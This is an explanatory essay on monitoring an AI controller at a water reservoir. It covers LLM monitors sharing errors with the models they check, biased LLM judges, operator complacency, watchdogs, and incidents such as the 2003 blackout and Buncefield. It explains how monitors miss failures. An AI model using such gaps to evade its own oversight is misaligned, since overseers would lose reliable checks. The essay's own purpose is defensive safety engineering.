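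Littlewood and Rushby treat false alarms, in which the monitor intervenes needlessly, in the same way as missed hazards. The monitor may be perfect in the sense that it never raises a false alarm, so they multiply the probability that it is imperfect by the rate of false alarms if it is. They add the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms, then multiply the total by the loss from each false alarm. The controller's reliability doesn't reduce this risk, because the monitor can raise a false alarm while the controller works perfectly.

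The requirement is therefore stricter where stopping is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of the monitor being imperfect with respect to false alarms might need to be no more than 1 in a million. If tests also show that an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm only around 1 time in 1,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection could be enough. They judge that a false fuel warning on the A340 would do fairly little harm, because the crew would just work through a standard checklist. For the American Airlines A300 whose instruments went blank during an upset, they conclude that this kind of monitor was probably unsuitable, because a needless reset could be fatal and an implausible reading was poor evidence of a failed data connection. Additional redundancy or checks on the data would have been better.

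At the reservoir, a needless 15-minute stop does little harm when the tank is full. It could be serious during a fire, when the town needs every pump. The company might therefore accept frequent interventions when the tank is nearly full and very few when it is nearly empty.

### One AI model watching another

Cost used to limit how many versions of a program people could write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. A company applies the same idea when it buys a language model from one supplier to monitor an AI controller from another, on the assumption that models from different companies make different mistakes.

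*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have given about 13% and 33%.

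Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points in the first collection and 2 in the second. A shared base architecture added about 8 points in the first collection. Pairs of accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

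These figures matter for a plant that stops when two models disagree. In the second collection, when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. But the figures don't show how often both models are wrong, and the definition of independence depends on that rate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer:

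κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. The paper's version of κ also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, but yes-or-no questions are enough to show the idea. Suppose a controller and its monitor are each right 90% of the time. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Both must then be wrong on 5.5% of questions, so the monitor is wrong in 55% of the cases where the controller is wrong. Judging the monitor by its overall error rate of 10% would greatly overstate the protection it offers.

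Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models with additional training to follow instructions.

Upgrading both the controller and the monitor can make each more accurate while reducing the share of the controller's errors that the monitor catches. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of decisions and the monitor shares a fifth of the controller's errors, so both are wrong on 2% of decisions. After an upgrade, each is wrong on only 2%, but the monitor shares 60% of the controller's errors, so both are wrong on 1.2%. Fewer errors go uncaught overall, but the monitor now catches only two fifths of the controller's errors, down from four fifths.

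Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without access to the correct ones, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. One judge marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from a rival, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the rival 51%. The preference remained after the team accounted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A water company that used a language model to label its test data could underestimate its monitor's miss rate if the two models made the same mistakes.

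Both studies predate the models of 2026, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from running pumps. Goel and colleagues also caution that the correlation they found between similarity and biased judgement doesn't prove that one causes the other. A controller that learned from gauge readings and a language model that reads hourly summaries may well share fewer errors than two language models would, but the company should measure this rather than assume it. It could collect the situations in which its controller failed, in simulation or in service, and count how often the proposed monitor approved the bad command. A monitor that approves 30% of these commands has a miss rate of 30% for this controller, whatever its accuracy elsewhere, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model.

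## The human operator as a monitor

A human operator can look like an easy way to get an independent check, because they share no code or training data with the AI controller. People also know things that no gauge measures. The operator on shift at the reservoir may know that a contractor is repairing the inlet valve, or that the fire brigade plans to draw a lot of water at noon. She may also recognise that a result such as brown water is unwanted, even though no written rule forbids it.

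A human operator's knowledge improves safety only if it covers cases that the automatic monitor misses. Suppose a flood monitor misses one hazard in 20 years because the level gauge sticks at 7 m. An operator who watches the same gauge will miss it too. If she also has a camera pointed at the water and catches half of these hazards in time, the town floods once in 40 years instead of once in 20. But she would have to notice the hazard after thousands of uneventful nights.

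### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. The paper was about the control computers of its time, but the argument also applies to AI controllers.

Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, which happens rarely and usually in difficult conditions.

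Taking over from the AI requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot in both directions. After a year of watching the AI, an operator who used to fill the tank by hand may be inexperienced again. She might also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from her own last correction.

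She also needs to understand the plant well enough to diagnose a fault. People build this understanding by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom lessons without practice are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. At the reservoir, this problem might appear only after the retirement of the last person who ran the pumps before the AI did.

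Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up with the situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no such preparation. The process is probably behaving abnormally by then, so she needs more skill than usual but is likely to have less.

Watching for faults is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for them, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator could copy "7.0 m" into the log every hour all night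 without realising that the gauge had stuck.

The controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the tank starts to leak 1 cubic metre a minute. The AI keeps the level on target by running the pumps at full power for another 72 minutes a day, so the level looks normal while the leak grows. An operator who filled the tank by hand would notice the longer pumping hours. Bainbridge concludes that the automatic system should also monitor unusual changes like this.

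Another difficulty applies especially to AI. If a computer decides faster than a person and considers more variables, nobody can check each decision as it is made. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the company bought the AI because it finds better pumping schedules than people do, an unusual schedule may be a saving or a mistake. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

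Many of the problems come from taking operators out of active control, so the argument doesn't show that operators are useless. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

### Experiments on complacency

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested how well people catch the failures of an automatic monitor. Twenty-four adults worked on a flight simulation in which they kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions. The team told the participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

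Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had up to ten seconds to respond. For half of the participants, the computer detected the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Average reliability was therefore the same for both groups.

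In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught. In each of the next 11 blocks, the group with varying reliability caught significantly more. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's remained low. The team switched the automatic detection off for the last 20 minutes. The group with constant reliability then improved but never caught up.

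Participants whose computer always missed 7 of 16 malfunctions were no more alert than those whose computer always missed 2. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who use a system that always behaves the same way form a fixed opinion of it early and stop checking. Researchers call this complacency, although a person with two other tasks may just be putting effort where it seems most useful.

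*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments on how well people detect automation failures, with 40 participants in four half-hour sessions. When participants had other tasks to do as well, they were substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

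This last result seems to conflict with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but the experiments presented far more failures than a real plant would. Even the more reliable computer in the 1992 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, while an operator at the reservoir might wait 20 years for the monitor's next miss. A person who can catch frequent failures in a quiet laboratory may still overlook a very rare one.

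A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both experts and beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because a decision aid didn't flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias. It also affects teams as well as individuals, so a second operator is a weaker safeguard than it might seem.

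These findings give reason to expect problems when people supervise AI controllers, but they don't show how large those problems would be. The early experiments used a scripted computer and a simulated cockpit, and there seem to be no comparable trials with waterworks operators and a modern AI. The concern remains even when the monitor is more reliable. If an AI monitor detects 99% of hazards and the operator catches half of the rest, together they detect 99.5%. If the monitor then stops working, the detection rate drops to whatever the operator can manage alone.

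### Too many alarms

An operator can also have too much to monitor. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* says that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The screens also lacked the necessary overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut.

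Suppose the operator at the reservoir needs ten seconds to read and acknowledge an alarm. Thirty alarms would then take her five minutes, with no time in between to work out what was causing them. A burst main could easily set off that many within a few minutes, as pressure, flow and level readings at several sites cross their limits. Adding another monitor would make this worse unless engineers also grouped or ranked its alarms.

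False alarms add to operators' workload on quieter days, especially when real hazards are rare. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further human error. Operators can also come to rely on the AI so much that they miss safety information whenever the AI does.

HSE notes that there were attempts to keep the unit at Milford Haven running when it should have been shut down. A clearer screen might have made the need to stop more obvious, but operators also have to know that they are allowed to stop production before they are certain of the cause.

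### How much time a person has

The pumps take four minutes to stop, so when the tank is five minutes from overflowing, the operator has one minute to notice the alarm, understand it and act. In the worst case, she has no time left when the water reaches the monitor's threshold of 9.3 m.

To give the operator t minutes at full pumping, the alarm has to sound at a lower level:

alarm level = 9.3 − 0.10 × t

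To give the operator five minutes, the alarm has to sound at 8.8 m. If she needs the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's manual operators took to get a feel for the process, it has to sound between 7.8 m and 6.3 m. The AI fills the tank to 8.5 m on an ordinary night, so an alarm that low would go off every night and she would soon ignore it.

The table compares decisions at the reservoir with the disconnections in the Iberian blackout.

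| Decision | Time available | What a person can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the rules when water starts to go stale | About four days | Ask the chemists, test samples and change the pumping |
| Approving tonight's filling plan | Hours | Compare the plan with known repairs, events and weather |
| Responding to an alarm at 8.8 m | 5 minutes | Look at a camera and stop the pumps |
| Stopping the pumps at 9.3 m | None in the worst case | Nothing until the automatic stop has acted |
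| Disconnecting a power plant during the cascade in Spain | Seconds | Nothing, except choosing the protection settings beforehand |

An operator in Spain who took half a minute to read an alarm and respond would have been too late to stop the cascade. A company could require a person to approve each action, but it would have to either delay the protection or let the equipment act before approval.

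Approval can be a formality even when no single decision is urgent. The reservoir's AI makes 1,440 decisions a day. If an operator spent 20 seconds on each, she would need eight hours a day for this one controller, and she would probably start pressing "approve" without looking. Bainbridge writes of a person who merely passes on a computer's instructions that "the computer could equally well activate a more reliable one". Approving one filling plan a day is much more realistic, provided that a monitor keeps the AI to the plan.

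Checking a computer's decisions can make people perform worse. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for plants that are simple and cheap to stop. Manual shutdown is an option if the process can safely continue for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the plant. At the reservoir, the automatic monitor should therefore stop the pumps, while the operator finds out why and decides how to keep the town supplied.

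### Who could run the plant by hand

That second job might last days if the AI controller and its supporting computers failed. The cybersecurity training organisation SANS asked about a similar situation in its 2026 survey of industrial sites. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control systems. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

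The "don't know" answers are hard to interpret because sources describe the respondents differently. Help Net Security describes them as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes them as IT and security professionals. A security specialist may not know whether the pump operators could manage, even if the operators themselves do. The 15% may also include some optimistic guesses, because respondents assessed their own organisations and did not have to demonstrate anything.

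The survey may also have attracted companies that already take security seriously, because a security-training organisation ran it. The research had sponsors, whom SANS (2026) thanks on its page. The survey covers resilience to cyber incidents in general, so it doesn't measure how AI controllers affect manual skills. It also provides little evidence about whether operators can take over within five minutes, which is a different skill from keeping a plant running for two days.

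Security chiefs were much more confident than the practitioners. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if their office computers were fully compromised, and 62% were relying on temporary manual control. This group was smaller than the main sample, so the comparison is only suggestive. The chiefs also said that office IT security had to take part in 83% of their exercises, but plant managers, engineers and operators in only 58%, so many companies evidently rehearse without requiring the people who would have to run the plant by hand.

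A written plan is not enough either. In an earlier SANS survey, 56% of organisations had documented and exercised a plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. Together, the two surveys are compatible with many companies having a plan that would not get them safely through two days. They don't show a decline from 56% to 15%, because they asked different questions.

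Experience is often concentrated in a few people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. This fits Bainbridge's concern about plants that depend on former manual operators, although the survey did not cover how those veterans learned their skills.

### The case for keeping a person

The strongest reason to keep an operator is that every automatic layer follows rules chosen in advance. When an event falls outside all of those rules, more monitors of the same kind don't help, but a person may still recognise that something is wrong and improvise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat variation in human performance as a liability. Without people's ability to adapt, few of the usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work.

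Human operators can also improvise badly, as those at Three Mile Island did when they cut the emergency water supply. This is a good reason not to let people override everything, but it doesn't justify removing them. The company can let the operator stop the AI at any time but require a check before she disables the overflow protection. For example, if she needs to restart the pumps during a fire after a false alarm, she could first have to confirm the water level by a method other than the gauge.

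An operator also has to be able to use her authority to stop the pumps. She doesn't really have that authority if she must call a manager at 3 a.m. or expects to be blamed for every needless stop. Since a 15-minute stop does little harm when the tank is nearly full, the company could let her stop the pumps on suspicion and review her reasons the next morning.

The operator also needs a way to check the gauge against a separate source, such as a camera, a pressure reading from the town's network or a colleague at the site. A second screen showing the same signal would repeat any error in it. Bainbridge passes on a suggestion to use directly wired displays for the main process information and software displays for the details. At the reservoir, the directly wired display could be a simple level indicator with its own sensor and cable, which would keep working if the computers failed.

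How long the operator has to respond depends partly on how the company runs the plant. If the AI pumps at half power above 8.8 m, the tank fills half as fast and she has more time. This somewhat reduces flexibility on nights with cheap electricity, but it may be the only way to give her enough time to make a real decision.

Practice is the most expensive condition to maintain. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If an operator ran the reservoir's pumps for one hour a day, the company would give up about 4% of the AI's savings, assuming they are spread evenly over the day. In a second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, twenty-four people performed the same cockpit tasks, and most of them alternated between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one task automated. The researchers found no lasting loss of performance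 when people returned to manual control. This is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't show whether performance would hold up after ten months without practice.

Where hands-on control is too risky, operators need a simulator. A crude one can teach how the tank behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends that trainers teach general problem-solving strategies and surprise trainees with rare events. A company shouldn't add failures to the live controller to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it.

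The company can also use the simulator to measure the operator's miss rate, as it would for any other monitor. It could freeze the simulated gauge a few times over many months and record how often she notices and how long she takes. She should have her usual phone calls and paperwork during the test, because participants in the 1993 experiments caught failures very efficiently when they had nothing else to do.

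## How the monitor itself is checked

A trainer who freezes a simulated gauge to check the operator can also make mistakes. A sceptic could argue that every safeguard at the reservoir can fail without anyone noticing, and that a check that may have failed unnoticed gives no assurance. The monitor would then need a second check, which would need a third, and so on without end. If this regress argument is right, the company never has grounds to rely on its monitor.

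Any check can fail unnoticed, but some failures are much easier to miss than others. A corroded float switch can go unnoticed for months, whereas an operator would soon notice stopped pumps. Engineers can often choose a design that fails in a way operators will notice.

The claim that a fallible check gives no assurance is too strong, because assurance comes in degrees. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the float switch is broken, and a technician's test finds nine faults in ten. If the switch passes, the chance that it is broken falls to

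(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2%. Now suppose the technician skips one test in 20 and signs the form anyway. A signed form then leaves a 0.3% chance of a broken switch, which is still far better than 2%. A supervisor who prevents half of the skipped tests would lower it to 0.25%. The supervisor removes much less doubt than the test did, so the company can reasonably stop there.

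The conclusion also depends on the false assumption that every check needs a new one above it. Two gauges can check each other, and an operator can test a monitor that also warns her when she forgets something. These arrangements don't remove all doubt, since frost could freeze both gauges, but they don't require an endless chain of checks.

### Designs that stop when something breaks

Engineers can wire the pumps to run only while the monitor supplies current to a relay. If the monitor loses power or somebody cuts the cable, the relay opens and the pumps stop, immediately exposing a fault that might otherwise have stayed hidden until the next flood. Many tank gauges use a similar method, sending 4 milliamps for empty and 20 for full, so a cut cable, which carries no current, can't be mistaken for an empty tank.

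A relay that stops the pumps when it loses current protects only against faults that interrupt the current. A frozen program may keep its output on, and relay contacts can weld together. The pumps will also stop whenever a fuse blows, and a crew tired of restarting them might bridge the relay with a wire.

Stopping also has to be safe. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* that no single response is safe for every machine, because a robot that is balancing or carrying a load can cause harm if it stops. At the reservoir, a long power fault could leave the town without water.

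### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

To catch a frozen program, engineers can have the monitor send a regular pulse, called a heartbeat, to a separate device called a watchdog timer. Each pulse restarts the timer's countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer opens the relay and the pumps stop.

The watchdog's waiting time affects the safe water level. Suppose the monitor reads the gauge once a minute and the watchdog waits 90 seconds. The monitor could freeze just after a reading slightly below the threshold. The pumps would run for another 1.5 minutes and then deliver water for up to 4 minutes while stopping, so the threshold would have to be

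10 − 0.10 × (1.5 + 4) − 0.2 = 9.25 m

If the monitor instead completes a check every ten seconds and the watchdog waits one minute, the company can keep the threshold at 9.3 m.

A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends it is running. If a separate task sends the heartbeat, it may continue after the monitor has stopped comparing readings with the limit. The program should therefore send it only at the end of each cycle, after reading the gauge, comparing the reading with the limit and setting the output. Even then, the heartbeat will continue normally if the limit is wrong.

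### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes how a broken alarm left operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, unaware that three high-voltage lines had failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official investigation, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs what happened minute by minute.

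FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came at 14:14. The company's later analysis suggests that the alarm program stalled while processing one event, and that new data piled up until they overflowed its buffers. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, so the operators could have searched the screens by hand if they had known about the failure. They didn't know, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition.

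At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, and a backup took over. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's IT staff, who finished restarting the first server at 15:08. Its startup diagnostics showed all the expected programs running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The IT staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were working again.

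The operators had other clues. Pens on the control room's paper charts were drawing a flat line at the last valid measurement, but there is no sign that any operator noticed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the information. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three lines touched overgrown trees and went out of service. The IT staff first heard about the missing alarms at 15:42, and the cascade began at about 16:06.

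The most important check FirstEnergy lacked was an alarm for the failure of the alarm system itself. A watchdog that checked that a dummy alarm passed through the program every minute could have warned the operators by about 14:16, almost 50 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. A heartbeat from the server would have been much less useful, because the server kept running for 27 minutes after the last alarm.

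The IT staff could also have sent a test alarm after the restart and asked an operator whether it appeared. When both servers failed, they could have told the control room, since they would have known that this stopped the alarms. FirstEnergy had reason to prepare for such a failure because the alarm program had failed before.

A check from outside the company was also unavailable for much of that afternoon. MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, had one program that estimated the state of the grid from measurements and another that simulated the loss of further lines. At around midday, an analyst switched off the first program's automatic schedule to investigate an error. He fixed the error but forgot to switch the schedule back on and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but the program then failed again because it lacked up-to-date information about a line. It did not return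 to full automatic operation until 16:04. A colleague could have confirmed that the schedule was running after the repair, or a timer could have triggered a warning after ten minutes without a new result.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This is fair, because people could have arranged every missing check beforehand. But even with working alarms, the trees would still have been untrimmed, and operators could still have responded badly to the alarms.

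Grid operators now have to show that they have an alarm process monitor, which notifies them when the alarm program fails. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* accepts operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications as evidence. A recent test would be much better evidence that the monitor works than a specification, which shows what the designers intended. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples of such monitors, and adds that a stalled alarm program should not make its monitor fail too.

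### Comparing sensors

Comparing two gauges can reveal a wrong reading, which a watchdog can't detect. If each of the reservoir's gauges is accurate to within 0.2 m, two healthy gauges can differ by at most 0.4 m, so a larger difference means at least one is faulty. But the comparison can be slow. If one gauge sticks during full pumping while reading 0.4 m higher than the other, the working gauge takes eight minutes to rise to 0.4 m above the stuck one. Until then, the monitor should act on the higher reading, so that one working gauge is enough to prevent a spill.

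When two gauges disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. A majority vote among three gauges can identify the faulty one, unless two share a fault. Engineers can also compare a command with its effect. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must gain altitude within three seconds of receiving a command to climb. The check for a stuck gauge at the reservoir works the same way, and a similar check could have prevented the explosion at Buncefield.

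### Proof tests and the Buncefield explosion

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. At 03:05 the reading on the tank's gauge stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. The gauge had three high-level alarms, but all relied on the same stuck reading. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves and sounded another alarm, but it did neither. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and a cloud of vapour exploded just after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

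*Buncefield*, by the UK regulators responsible for major accident hazards (the COMAH Competent Authority), explains why the switch on Tank 912 failed. Raising the switch's test lever simulated a full tank, and the switch worked normally when the lever was horizontal. The lower position was useful only for switches that detected low levels, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but Motherwell, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever could therefore stay in the lower position or fall into it.

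This is a serious problem for proof tests because technicians could raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a pass and leave the switch unable to work. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* therefore warns them to return the lever to its correct position and lock it there.

The earlier calculation for the float switch did not include any harm from testing. If one test in 20 leaves the switch disabled, the chance that it is out of action rises from 2% before the test to about 5% after a passed test. More frequent testing lowers the λT/2 estimate, but it would also give more opportunities to leave the switch disabled.

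Several parties could have prevented the failure. TAV, the manufacturer, could have reviewed the design and explained that the padlock was essential. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, which is better than relying on someone to remember a padlock. Motherwell's staff could have asked what the padlock was for and checked the lever after each test. The site operator could have insisted on understanding the switch before accepting it.

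The operator and Motherwell also had ample warning about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, but nobody found out why it kept sticking. Some incidents were never entered in the fault log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed. A manager who reviewed a complete log each month could have taken the tank out of service until somebody found the cause.

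The gauging system could also have compared expected and actual movement in the tank. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes an alarm function for this, but apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The COMAH Competent Authority mentions a similar alarm only in later versions of the system. On either account, the operator could have had such an alarm, by using the function it had or by upgrading. Before a late increase, the pipeline's flow rate was 550 cubic metres an hour, so 15 minutes of filling should have raised the contents by about 2% of the tank's capacity. An alarm for a flat reading could therefore have sounded more than two hours before the spill.

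The supervisors would have found it hard to do this comparison themselves because they couldn't see the flow rate in this pipeline and could view only one tank fully on their screen at a time. The screen also had a red emergency stop button that should have closed the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors didn't know this, and Motherwell could have discovered it by pressing the button once.

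A good proof test covers the whole chain, from the sensor to the equipment that has to stop. At the reservoir, lifting the float by hand tests the relay and the pumps, but doesn't show that rising water would lift the float. Engineers could test this by slowly raising the water to the float, which is much safer than doing the same with petrol. But they would first have to switch off the 9.3 m monitor, and somebody might forget to switch it back on, as the analyst at MISO did. A second person should therefore check the monitor afterwards, preferably with a simulated high reading that ought to stop the pumps.

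### Monitor code generated from a specification

Proof tests find broken parts, but they are a poor way to find rare programming mistakes. Engineers can avoid many of these by writing the rule in a formal language and letting a tool produce the code. Schirmer and colleagues argue that such rules are shorter and easier to read than handwritten code, and that engineers can validate the tools independently of any one aircraft. One rule for a NASA research aircraft says that it must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command:

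□ ( command = takeoff → ◇[0,40] altitude ≥ 600 )

This has the same form as the reservoir's rule about falling to 9.0 m within 30 minutes.

Tools for the monitoring language RTLola can calculate an upper limit on the memory a monitor will need before it starts. They can also translate the monitor's rule into ordinary program code, with annotations that let a separate verifier prove that the code means the same as the rule. This prevents translation mistakes such as a programmer typing "greater than" instead of "less than".

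Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, starts from a proof that a model of the whole system is safe:

A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S

If the starting conditions A hold, the safety property S holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the plant responds. The proof covers only a plant that behaves like the model, so Platzer's method, ModelPlex, turns the model into a monitor through a series of proved steps. The monitor checks whether the model allows each command and whether the plant responds as the model predicts. At the reservoir, it would detect the mismatch as soon as larger pumps filled the tank faster than predicted, then switch control to the fallback, ideally while the tank still had room.

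Generated code is only as good as the rule it is generated from, just as two programs written from one specification are only as good as that specification. The verifier may also contain a mistake and so need checking itself, but the mistake does harm only if the generated code is also wrong and the verifier misses that particular error. This is much less likely than an error in unverified code.

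### Controlling later changes

A monitor that was correct when installed can become wrong when someone changes a threshold, a sensor or the AI model. Change control is meant to catch this. Before a change goes live, an engineer lists the assumptions it could affect, repeats the relevant tests and records the new version, and another person approves the change. For the larger pumps, the list would include the fill rate, which determines the threshold.

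Yang and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the change. A minor update may need only a few repeated tests, while a change to the equipment's physical power or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. Replacing the reservoir's gauge with an identical one might take an afternoon of checks, but giving the AI control of a second inlet would require engineers to recalculate the recoverable set.

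The procedure helps only if people use it. Buncefield's safety report required a formal review when staff replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for the new switch in 2004. Gradual changes are even easier to miss. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002, and the supervisors had less and less time to watch each tank. The water company should also review its assumptions at fixed intervals, such as once a year, even if nobody has reported a change.

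### When the AI is retrained

An update to the AI controller can invalidate evidence about the monitor even if the monitor is unchanged. Suppose the old AI caused five hazards a year and the monitor missed 1% of them, or one every 20 years. If the retrained AI causes 50 a year, the monitor will miss one every two years at the same miss rate. The new hazards may also be harder to detect, which would raise the miss rate above 1%.

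Some of the evidence is still valid. The 9.3 m threshold holds because it already assumes full pumping. The float switch tests also hold, unless the AI now starts and stops the pumps so often that the relay wears out sooner.

Other guarantees depend on details that an update can change. Slagel and colleagues treat the AI as a black box in their machine-checked proofs, but they still assume limits on the aircraft's speed and on the time between checks. In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. While working on the proof, the team discovered that it held only if the time between checks was at most

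(highest speed − lowest speed) / braking rate

The monitor must check at least once every five seconds when speeds are between 10 and 20 metres a second and braking is 2 metres a second squared. The proof does not cover a monitor that checks less often.

The reservoir has a similar weakness if its monitor uses the higher limit of 9.55 m for half-speed pumping. That limit relies on the AI keeping the pumps at half speed until the next check, a minute later. If an update lets the AI change its command every ten seconds, the AI could request half speed at the check and full speed ten seconds later. The water could then rise almost a quarter of a metre above the brim before the pumps stopped. The company would have to check every command or return to the 9.3 m limit.

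Engineers can run the new AI in a simulator with the existing monitor and measure the miss rate again. They can also run it in the background at the real reservoir, with live readings but no control of the pumps, to see how often the monitor would have rejected its commands. But the old AI still controls the water level during this trial, so engineers learn little about situations that only the new AI would create. A sensible next step would be a short period of real operation with a lower maximum level, perhaps 8.5 m.

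Yang and colleagues warn against releasing an update just because its average performance has improved, and recommend particular care with AI that keeps learning while in use. If the reservoir's AI changed every night, engineers would never have a stable version to test. The company could let the AI collect data continuously but install a new version only once a month, after testing.

### Five entries for every monitored condition

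In July 2026, Yang and colleagues published their framework for robots and other AI systems that act on the physical world. They want engineers to specify, for every monitored condition, the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for resolving the problem. The table applies this to the reservoir, with a monitor that completes a check every ten seconds.

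| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank has room for the water still to come | Level gauge, every 10 seconds | 9.3 m or more | Send the stop command within 50 seconds | Operator on shift |
| The gauge responds to pumping | Gauge and pump command, every minute | No rise during 5 minutes of full pumping | Stop the pumps at once and measure the level with a tape before restarting | Maintenance engineer |
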